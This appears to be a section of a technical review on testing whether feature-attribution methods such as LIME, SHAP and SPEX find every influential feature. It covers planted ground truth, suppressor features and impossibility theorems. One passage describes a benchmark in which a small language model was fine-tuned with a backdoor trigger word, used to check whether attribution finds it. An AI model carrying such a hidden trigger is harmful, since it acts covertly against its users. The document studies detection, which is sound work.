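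Zhou and colleagues applied the same technique to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The researchers examined its attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different words and which some researchers treat as attribution. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

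Models that select a few words before predicting did much better, coming close to the best possible precision and recall in nearly all settings. But when Zhou and colleagues left the articles in one half of each review unrelated to the label, some of these models selected those articles and missed ones that mattered.

### Planted triggers in newer models

Later benchmarks extend this idea with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model respond in a fixed way. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give one particular response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded most reliably, the trigger word should receive nearly all the credit:

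| Method | Share of attribution on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 100% |
| Shapley sampling | 66.9% |
| LIME | 36.7% |
| KernelSHAP | 13.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.0% |

Removing one word at a time is ideal here because a single word controls the response. If either of two trigger words were enough to produce the response, this method would miss both, as in function (b). Shapley sampling may have given a third of the credit to other words because they affect how likely the response is once the trigger is removed.

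In a second version of the model, which responded less reliably, no method gave the trigger more than 7.8%. The model's lower reliability may partly explain the low scores, so this version is a weaker test of the methods.

For images, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) measures recall directly, as the share of the trigger that a method finds. All three gradient-based methods did better when the tester ranked pixels by the absolute values of their scores rather than by their signed scores. A signed ranking puts strongly negative pixels last, so a user could miss an influential feature that the method had found.

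Lee and colleagues' own image tests show why an accurate model is important. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much attribution fell on the shape. With balanced backgrounds, the share was about 95% for a convolutional network but only about 70% for a vision transformer, which was also less accurate (82% compared with 86%) and may have used the background. When certain backgrounds appeared more often with certain shapes, the convolutional network's share dropped to about 50%. A faithful method should show such a drop if the network has learned to use the background.

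Ordinary prompts rarely allow a test for missed features. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts irrelevant text into prompts and checks that it receives a low score. The test does not assess the scores of the original parts of the prompt, because a low score there could be correct or could mean that the method missed an influential feature.

### Trained models with a readable structure

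Another way to know the right answer is to train a model whose structure remains visible. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) uses models that add up separate terms, each depending on one or a few features. After training, the value of each term is exactly its contribution to the prediction, whatever rule generated the data.

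They first tested five methods on 2,000 random formulas. Errors grew for every method as the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction increased. SHAP did best overall. They then trained models on real data and measured the angle between the true contributions and the estimated ones, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation:

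| Data | Model | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| FICO credit | neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Boston housing | smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing | neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Handwritten digits | neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP's failures on random formulas don't mean it fails on every trained model, since it was nearly perfect on the credit and housing models. However, those models have an additive structure that suits SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer expect ordinary neural networks to contain more interactions and therefore be harder to explain.

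Their test can't detect when a method misses a feature inside an interaction. If a model contains the term x1·x2, the test adds the scores of x1 and x2 and compares the total with the value of the term, so a method could give all the credit to x1 and none to x2 without being penalized. In function (a), the product is 0 at the target, so two scores of zero count as correct even though both features are relevant under neighbourhood dependence.

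*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) also uses an additive model, but tests whether its method recovers planted features. The model is a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and it has a separate term for every feature and interaction. The method divides each term equally among the features in it. It computes the resulting Shapley values exactly, in time that grows with the square of the number of features, and also gives the uncertainty of each score.

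They generated 1,000 records with 20 independent features and planted two, three or four of them in each of four formulas. One formula is x1² − 0.5x2² + sin(2πx1). After training, they explained 500 records per dataset and averaged the ranks of the planted features. Unlike the median rank in Chen and colleagues' test, this average gets worse if even one planted feature ranks low.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that their method recovered the planted features more reliably than LIME and several versions of SHAP, though they show the results only as plots. The result supports exact computation, but computing scores exactly doesn't remove SHAP's underlying weakness. With independent features, the method's scores equal SHAP scores with a marginal average, so both features in function (a) would still score zero. The uncertainty around each score could help a user here, since a score near zero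 with a wide margin is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. The test also doesn't show how the method performs when features are correlated.

### What correlation changes

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, and the tester's rule outputs x1. A network could learn x1, x2, their average, or 2x1 − x2, and each would fit the data perfectly. If it learned x2, a faithful explanation would have a recall of zero on this benchmark. LIME and SHAP with a marginal average would also query the network on inputs where x1 and x2 differ. The training data contain no such inputs, so they don't determine how the network behaves there.

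*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library that lets the tester set the correlation between features. In its standard experiments, the features follow a joint normal distribution, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The outcome follows a linear rule or one of several nonlinear rules, and the attribution methods then explain a model trained on this data.

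The main measure is faithfulness, the correlation between a method's scores for the features and how much the model's output changes when each feature is hidden. To hide a feature, the tester averages the output over that feature's plausible values, given the other features. On the linear rule with independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. As ρ rose to 0.99, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90%, and most other methods also got worse.

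Part of this drop may come from how faithfulness is measured. Suppose a model outputs x1 + x2 and both features equal 1. If the features are independent with mean zero, hiding x1 lowers the expected output from 2 to 1. If ρ is 0.99, x2 almost determines x1, and hiding x1 lowers the expected output only to 1.99. The model depends on x1 just as much in both cases. More generally, when correlation is high, the measured changes depend on how unusual each value is given the others. A method that describes the model accurately can therefore score lower on faithfulness without missing any feature.

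Liu and colleagues recognise this distinction. Their library also has a version of each measure that fills in hidden values without using correlations, and they recommend these versions for questions such as why a model refused a loan.

The ranking of methods also depends heavily on the measure. For a network trained on a nonlinear additive rule with ρ = 0.5, a version of SHAP that uses the conditional average had the highest faithfulness, at 0.80, compared with 0.65 for standard SHAP and 0.52 for LIME. L2X scored 0.00, no better than random weights. breakDown scored only 0.11 on faithfulness but ranked first on monotonicity, which measures whether adding features in order of importance produces steadily larger or smaller changes. Its monotonicity score was 0.56, only slightly above the 0.53 for random weights.

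The library's five measures don't include recall. Since 2021, benchmarks such as XAI-Units have made it easier to know what a model does, but none of the results described here come from a test that varies the correlation between features and counts the features each method misses in a known model.

### A feature that only removes noise

Correlation can also make a feature useful to a model when that feature alone contains no information about the outcome. Suppose s is the signal we want to predict and d is unrelated noise. We can't observe s directly, but we have two measurements:

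x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers s exactly. It uses x2 even though x2 has no correlation with s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a medical example. A model could detect epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a probe in a healthy region to subtract background noise. If an explanation highlights both regions, a doctor may conclude that the healthy one is also diseased.

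The table compares several measures of importance, assuming that s and d are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target has s = 1 and d = 2, so x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the model outputs 1.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, marginal average | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, conditional average | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Added error without the feature (LOCO) | 1 | 0.5 |
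| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 |

Marking x2 is a hit if we want the features that influence the model, because changing x2 from 2 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 3. But it is a false alarm if we want the features associated with the outcome, because knowing x2 alone wouldn't improve a guess about s.

Even if we ask only about the data, whether x2 is informative depends on what else we know. With x1 alone, the best prediction leaves half of the variation in s unexplained. Adding x2 removes all of that error, so LOCO gives x2 a nonzero score. x2 is a false alarm only if we require a feature to be informative by itself. By that standard, both features in the XOR rule would also be false alarms, because neither one alone predicts the label.

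### PatternLocal and XAI-TRIS

Gjølbye and colleagues want explanations to leave out suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the weights of a local linear surrogate, such as LIME's. It then calculates the surrogate's output ỹ for real records near the target and gives feature i the score

ai = Cov(xi, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where Cov and Var are the covariance and variance among those records, with nearby records counting more, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the result. The score measures how much a feature varies together with the surrogate's output. In the example above, the surrogate's output is x1 − x2 = s. With equal weight on all records and λ = 0, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

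Gjølbye and colleagues also include a suppressor, x3, in an XOR problem with x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The label depends on the sign of s1·s2, and the best model computes this product as (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The product's derivative with respect to x3 is s1 − s2, which is rarely zero. In their simulation, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

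The proof that x3 scores zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but PatternLocal gives more weight to nearby records. The weighted covariances match those of the whole dataset only if the kernel is very wide. In the two-feature example, a bell-shaped kernel with a standard deviation of 1 gives scores of 0.67 for x1 and −0.33 for x2. A very narrow kernel gives them equal and opposite scores, as the surrogate does. PatternLocal therefore removes a suppressor completely only when the kernel is so wide that the method loses much of its focus on the target.

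The main test is XAI-TRIS, an image benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe published in 2024. Each dataset contains 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which faint shapes built from four blocks appear against random noise. In the linear version, the label depends on which of two shapes appears. In the XOR version, both shapes appear, and the label depends on whether their signs match. In a third version, the shapes move and rotate. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed. Smoothing creates suppressors, because background pixels then help a model estimate the noise that covers the shape.

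In Gjølbye and colleagues' plots of the XAI-TRIS results, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shape versions. When the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the XOR version, every other method got worse, but PatternLocal stayed stable.

They give exact figures for a second benchmark of brain scans with artificial lesions. Each table cell shows the percentage of importance that fell outside the lesions, then the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the explanation and the lesions. Lower is better for both.

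| Method | All scores | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 96.9 / 0.17 | 82.7 / 0.10 |
| LIME | 97.1 / 0.17 | 97.6 / 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 89.4 / 0.10 | 53.8 / 0.17 |
| Sobel edge filter | 95.0 / 0.14 | 100 / 0.28 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than integrated gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the highest scores, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but 83% of the importance it assigned still fell outside the lesions.

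Neither benchmark is a good test of missed features. A method can get a perfect score on the percentage outside the lesions by marking one small part of one lesion and nothing else. Gjølbye and colleagues chose this measure because a model may use only some of the informative pixels. PatternLocal marked an average of 2.5 image segments per scan, and each scan contained three to five lesions, so it probably left some out. But all the lesions in a scan have the same type of shape, so the network may have needed only one of them.

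The edge filters raise a more basic doubt about using these benchmarks to judge explanations of a model. A Sobel filter highlights sharp edges in an image without using the network. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, the edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better. They can find the shapes without showing whether a particular network used them.

Gjølbye and colleagues calculate PatternLocal's covariances with the surrogate's output instead of the true label, because using the label would "explain the task, not the model". But a feature can vary with the model's output without affecting it. In the earlier example of a model that outputs x1 and ignores a correlated x2, PatternLocal with a very wide kernel gives x2 a score of 0.8. SHAP with the conditional average also gives this unused feature a nonzero score.

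PatternLocal can therefore mislead someone checking the model, by missing a feature the model uses and assigning importance to one the model ignores. A doctor who wants to locate the disease may accept both errors, since the noise probe isn't a sign of epilepsy and a correlated region may be one. An engineer who maintains the system needs to know about the probe, because a fault in it would change the predictions.

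## Can any method guarantee to find every influential feature?

No method that can only query the model can guarantee to find every influential feature in a practical number of queries. A guarantee becomes possible if the user can rule out some kinds of model in advance or inspect the model's internals, but the exact search can still take too long.

Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only when all 20 match one hidden pattern. The target point doesn't match it, so the output there is 0. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the pattern could be any of them except the target. All 20 features influence the model, because changing any one of them in the matching input turns the output from 1 to 0. But a query shows this only if it hits the pattern exactly. Every other query returns 0 and rules out a single candidate, so it gives no hint about where to look next.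 If every candidate is equally likely, the chance that 5,000 different queries (LIME's default number) ever see the output change is

5,000 / 1,048,575 ≈ 0.48%

In the other 99.5% of cases, the answers match those of a model that always outputs 0, so LIME, SHAP and RbX would give no feature any importance. Checking every input would take about 17 minutes at 1,000 queries per second, but with 50 features it would take more than 35,000 years.

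The example uses neighbourhood dependence with a neighbourhood that includes every input. Under the sufficient-set definition, the relevant features are only those where the target differs from the pattern, since holding any one of them fixed keeps the output at 0. The search is no easier, because identifying those features means finding the pattern.

A pattern found in one input in a million may hardly matter if inputs arrive at random, but it does matter if someone has planted it as a backdoor and knows how to trigger it.

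### Assumptions that make the search feasible

The simplest restriction is to limit the neighbourhood. If the user cares only about changes to at most three of the 20 features, there are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 altered inputs. A method that queries the model on all of them will find every feature that matters within that distance, whatever the model is. With 100 features, the same search takes 166,750 queries.

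Limiting the number of features that interact also helps. Suppose the pattern involves only 10 of the 20 features, so that one input in 1,024 matches it. Then 5,000 random queries have a 99.2% chance of including at least one match. The method can take a matching input and change its 20 features one at a time, and the 10 that switch the output back to 0 are the influential ones.

For features that vary continuously, smoothness can replace these limits. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the largest change in any feature. If the output at some point differs from the original prediction by ε, it also differs at every point less than ε/L away, so a method can't miss the change if its queries are close enough together.

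Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give an example with ten features. Each feature can rise by up to 0.05, L is 1, and the user wants to detect any rise in the output of at least 0.01. They calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect such a rise more than 90% of the time. Their calculation overlooks that the output might rise only near a corner of the region, where random queries seldom fall. A 90% chance of detecting the rise would then require about 22 million queries. Using a regular grid, which means dividing each feature's range into three and querying the centre of every block, takes 3^10 = 59,049 queries and is certain to detect the rise.

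With 20 features, the grid would need about 3.5 billion queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the number of queries as features are added. With p features and the numbers in their example, the worst-case rate of correct detections after n queries can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most n/2^p. For 5,000 queries and 20 features, this is again 0.48%. The limit holds even if every query also returns the model's gradient.

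### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The same paper's main theorem (*PNAS*, 2024) is about what a user can infer from attribution scores. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP with a marginal average. Completeness, called efficiency for Shapley values, means that the scores add up to a difference in the model's output. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

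The theorem also requires a class of models that can behave in any chosen way near the target and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks can. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with one feature shows why these conditions cause problems. Completeness alone determines that feature's score, which must equal the model's output at the target minus its average output over the baseline. In the table, the target is x = 0.5 and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

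| Model's output | Slope at the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 |
| abs(x) | 1 | 0 |
| x if positive, otherwise −3x | 1 | −0.5 |
| constant | 0 | 0 |
| −abs(x) | −1 | 0 |

The three models with a slope of 1 are identical for every positive x, but the feature's score is positive in one, zero in another and negative in the third. When the score is zero, the output can be rising, falling or flat at the target. By linearity, adding functions of other features doesn't change this feature's score, so the same problem occurs in models with more features.

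Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours near the target, there are two models, one with each behaviour, for which the feature gets the same score. A user who sees only the score can't tell the models apart.

Such methods do "no better than random guessing" in a worst-case sense. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output near the target depends on a feature. The theorem shows that the rule's lowest detection rate across models can't exceed its highest false-alarm rate, so a user who ignores the score and flips a coin does at least as well. Because these are worst-case rates, the theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on a typical model.

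Bilodeau and colleagues also studied less extreme cases. They proved that, for a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the target more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature increased the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images, where each test concerned a single pixel.

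The researchers scored these answers against the truth, which they found by querying the model on 20 altered copies of the target for each feature. Their SHAP estimates on the tabular data could take up to 50,000 model evaluations per target. The theorem does not apply to direct queries because they show the behaviour in question, so the user does not have to infer it from a score. In the table above, one query at x = 0.6 distinguishes the constant model from abs(x). But the user has to state the question precisely, including which features may change, how far, and how large a change in the output counts. If many features may change together, the query limit applies again.

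People may mistake an attribution of zero for proof that a feature has no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid without further assumptions.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that fail either condition. Gradients are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they can be used to correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes. LIME, RbX and R-LOCO aren't complete either. RbX reports escape distances, which need not add up to a difference in output, and R-LOCO reports increases in error. SHAP with a conditional average is also outside the theorem, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. Methods outside the theorem may still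 miss influential features. RbX has no proof of detection power, and the query limit applies to every method that gets information about the model only by querying it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns rankings of correlated features. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Suppose two models of the same data are equally accurate, but one relies more on income and the other on spending. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. This is a serious problem for anyone who retrains a model and expects the same explanation, but it doesn't prevent a method from finding every feature that influences a particular model.

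### Using the model's internals

In the hidden-pattern example, someone who can inspect the model can read the pattern directly. For larger models, the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Most of the theory concerns minimal sufficient sets because they define relevance exactly.

Necessary features, which belong to every minimal sufficient set, are easy to find with the single-change test. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) point out in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that the test is practical for any model, including a neural network, if each feature has only a few possible values. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

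It is much harder to decide whether a feature belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The table combines results from Capdevielle and Cifuentes and from Huang and colleagues.

| Type of model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast: the time grows with the number of features and the square of the tree's size |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature never lowers the output) | NP-hard |
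| Decision diagram that tests each feature at most once on any path | NP-hard |
| Set of rules such as "A and B, or C and D" | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Random forest, boosted trees or neural network | at most Σ₂ᵖ |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that includes NP and, most theorists believe, harder problems too. It arises here because a method has to find a suitable set of features and then check it against every possible setting of the others. Capdevielle and Cifuentes describe the question as open for a more restricted kind of decision diagram, in which every path tests the features in the same order.

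Finding every relevant feature is easy for decision trees because each way the prediction can change corresponds to a leaf. For each leaf whose prediction differs from the target's, the algorithm lists the features whose tests the target fails on the path to that leaf. It then discards any list that contains a shorter one. The features in the remaining lists are exactly the relevant ones.

On the credit-scoring tree from the RbX paper, the lists include {risk estimate, last inquiry} and {risk estimate, last delinquency}, and no shorter list eliminates either one. The algorithm would therefore find last delinquency, which RbX appears to miss.

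Huang and colleagues have an algorithm for monotonic classifiers that only needs to query the classifier. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, it holds them at the target's values and sets all the others first to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the output is the same both times, every combination in between must also give that output, so two queries replace a search through all the combinations. The algorithm then lets the feature in question vary too. If the output can now change, the feature is relevant.

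The problem is still NP-hard because the number of sets to try can grow exponentially, but the method was usually fast in tests. Huang and colleagues asked 200 questions about a monotonic network trained on each of five tabular datasets. Each question took at most 424 queries and about 40 seconds. They also tested logical circuits with 183 to 513 features, using the circuits' internal structure. The average time for each circuit was under 25 seconds, although the slowest question took almost 16 minutes.

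*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) argues that a problem can be intractable in theory but manageable in practice, because automated reasoning has improved greatly. These running times support that view for monotonic models and circuits, but Huang and colleagues didn't test unrestricted neural networks or large forests.

A complete explanation may also be too long to use. In the circuits, between 85% and 100% of the randomly chosen features were relevant, so a complete explanation could list hundreds of features. Ranking them is also difficult. Even for a decision tree, Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting how many minimal sufficient sets contain a given feature is #P-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

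### Tests that control false alarms

Statistical tests offer a weaker guarantee. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) tests whether a prediction differs significantly from the one expected if uninformative values replaced some of the features. One version of the test provably controls the false discovery rate but was not yet practical for large problems. The other is approximate but works on real datasets. Both had high power in simulations compared with existing attribution methods.

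*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) also controls false discoveries and works with any predictive model. However, it selects features that matter across a dataset, so it can't explain why one applicant was refused.

Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't limit how many influential features a test misses. A test that never reports a feature has a false discovery rate of zero and a recall of zero. High power in a simulation shows that a test can find the kinds of influence in that simulation, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will find every influential feature in other models.

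Raising the threshold for reporting a feature makes a test miss more influential features but report fewer that have no influence. Suppose a model has 100 features, of which 10 influence the prediction. Each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of the influential features have a mean of 2, and those of the others have a mean of 0. The table shows the average results at four thresholds.

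| Report scores above | Influential features found | False alarms | Recall | Share of reported features that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 84% | 63% |
| 0 | 9.8 | 45.0 | 98% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold finds more influential features but adds false alarms even faster. An auditor looking for a protected characteristic might accept a threshold of 1 and check the 23 or so reported features by hand, but a doctor choosing a treatment might not.

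More queries can improve both results. Four times as many samples would halve the noise, and a test with the same 0.1 false alarms as the top row would then find 8.4 of the influential features instead of 1.6. This works only if an influential feature's true score is not zero. In function (a), LIME's scores for both features average zero, so extra samples only bring the estimates closer to that wrong value. Guaranteeing a certain recall therefore requires an assumption about the smallest effect that an influential feature can have on its score.

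The tests' results also depend on the comparison they use. Like SHAP, a test for unusual predictions can miss an influential feature at its average value.

### Searching for interactions in language models

A prompt can contain hundreds of words, and language models often respond to combinations of them. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" look negative on their own, but together they are positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) searches for such interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 features, which can be words, sentences or patches of an image. Earlier methods that score interactions could handle only about 20 features.

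SPEX hides different sets of features and records the model's output for each set. The output can be written as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of features. Each term is added if an even number of the features in its group are hidden and subtracted if the number is odd. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that these involve small groups, usually of fewer than five features.

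SPEX chooses which features to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The code lets SPEX combine the model's outputs into totals that mostly contain only one large term each. SPEX then identifies the features in that term's group from how the total's sign changes between sets of queries.

The number of queries is roughly

3 · 2^8 · 5 · log n

for n features, with the settings that Kang and colleagues used. For 100 features, this comes to about 20,000 queries, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. There are about 79 million groups of up to five features, so checking each one would be far more expensive. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of n, 1,000 features need only about one and a half times as many queries as 100.

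Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles. They checked whether SPEX recovers the sentences that people had labelled as necessary for each answer. SPEX had the highest recovery rate of the interaction methods at every number of queries tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its top group of three matched the three labelled sentences.

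The "recovery rate" is the average share of labelled sentences within each of the ten highest-ranked groups, so it is closer to precision than recall. A group that consists of only one labelled sentence gets a perfect score, even if the other two labelled sentences are missing. The labels mark the sentences a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from the ones the model used.

ProxySPEX needs fewer queries than SPEX because it assumes that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If three words interact, for example, pairs of those words tend to have an effect too. Butler and colleagues observed this pattern in samples from two tasks, where more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which learn this kind of structure well, to the model's outputs for randomly hidden features,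 and then extracts the important groups from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy in predicting the model's output with about a tenth of the queries, which would be around 2,000 for 100 features.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a linear model without interactions, fitted by the Lasso. Each method selected the features whose removal it predicted would change the output most. ProxySPEX used about 2,800 to 4,400 queries for each image and caption, and about 16,000 to 37,000 for each film review of 256 to 512 words. Removing the features it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the Lasso, so ProxySPEX found a more influential set. The comparison doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows the full set of features that influenced these models.

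Each method's assumptions determine what it can find. Function (b) suits both methods if we treat hiding a feature as making it negative. The output is then a constant plus three terms of equal size, one for each feature and one for the pair. An XOR rule suits only SPEX. Its output depends only on whether an even or odd number of the two features is hidden, so the pair has a large term but neither feature has one of its own. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on functions with few interactions but no such hierarchy.

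Both fail on the 20-feature hidden pattern. Its output is spread equally over all 1,048,576 terms, each about a millionth in size, so there are no large terms to find. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail on models without the sparse structure SPEX relies on.

A good overall fit can't rule out such a failure. Both papers measure how well the fitted function predicts the model's output when each feature has an even chance of being hidden. A response that requires ten particular words would appear in only about one in 1,024 of these tests. The function could miss that response and still predict the output well overall, even if the prompt the user wants explained contains all ten words.
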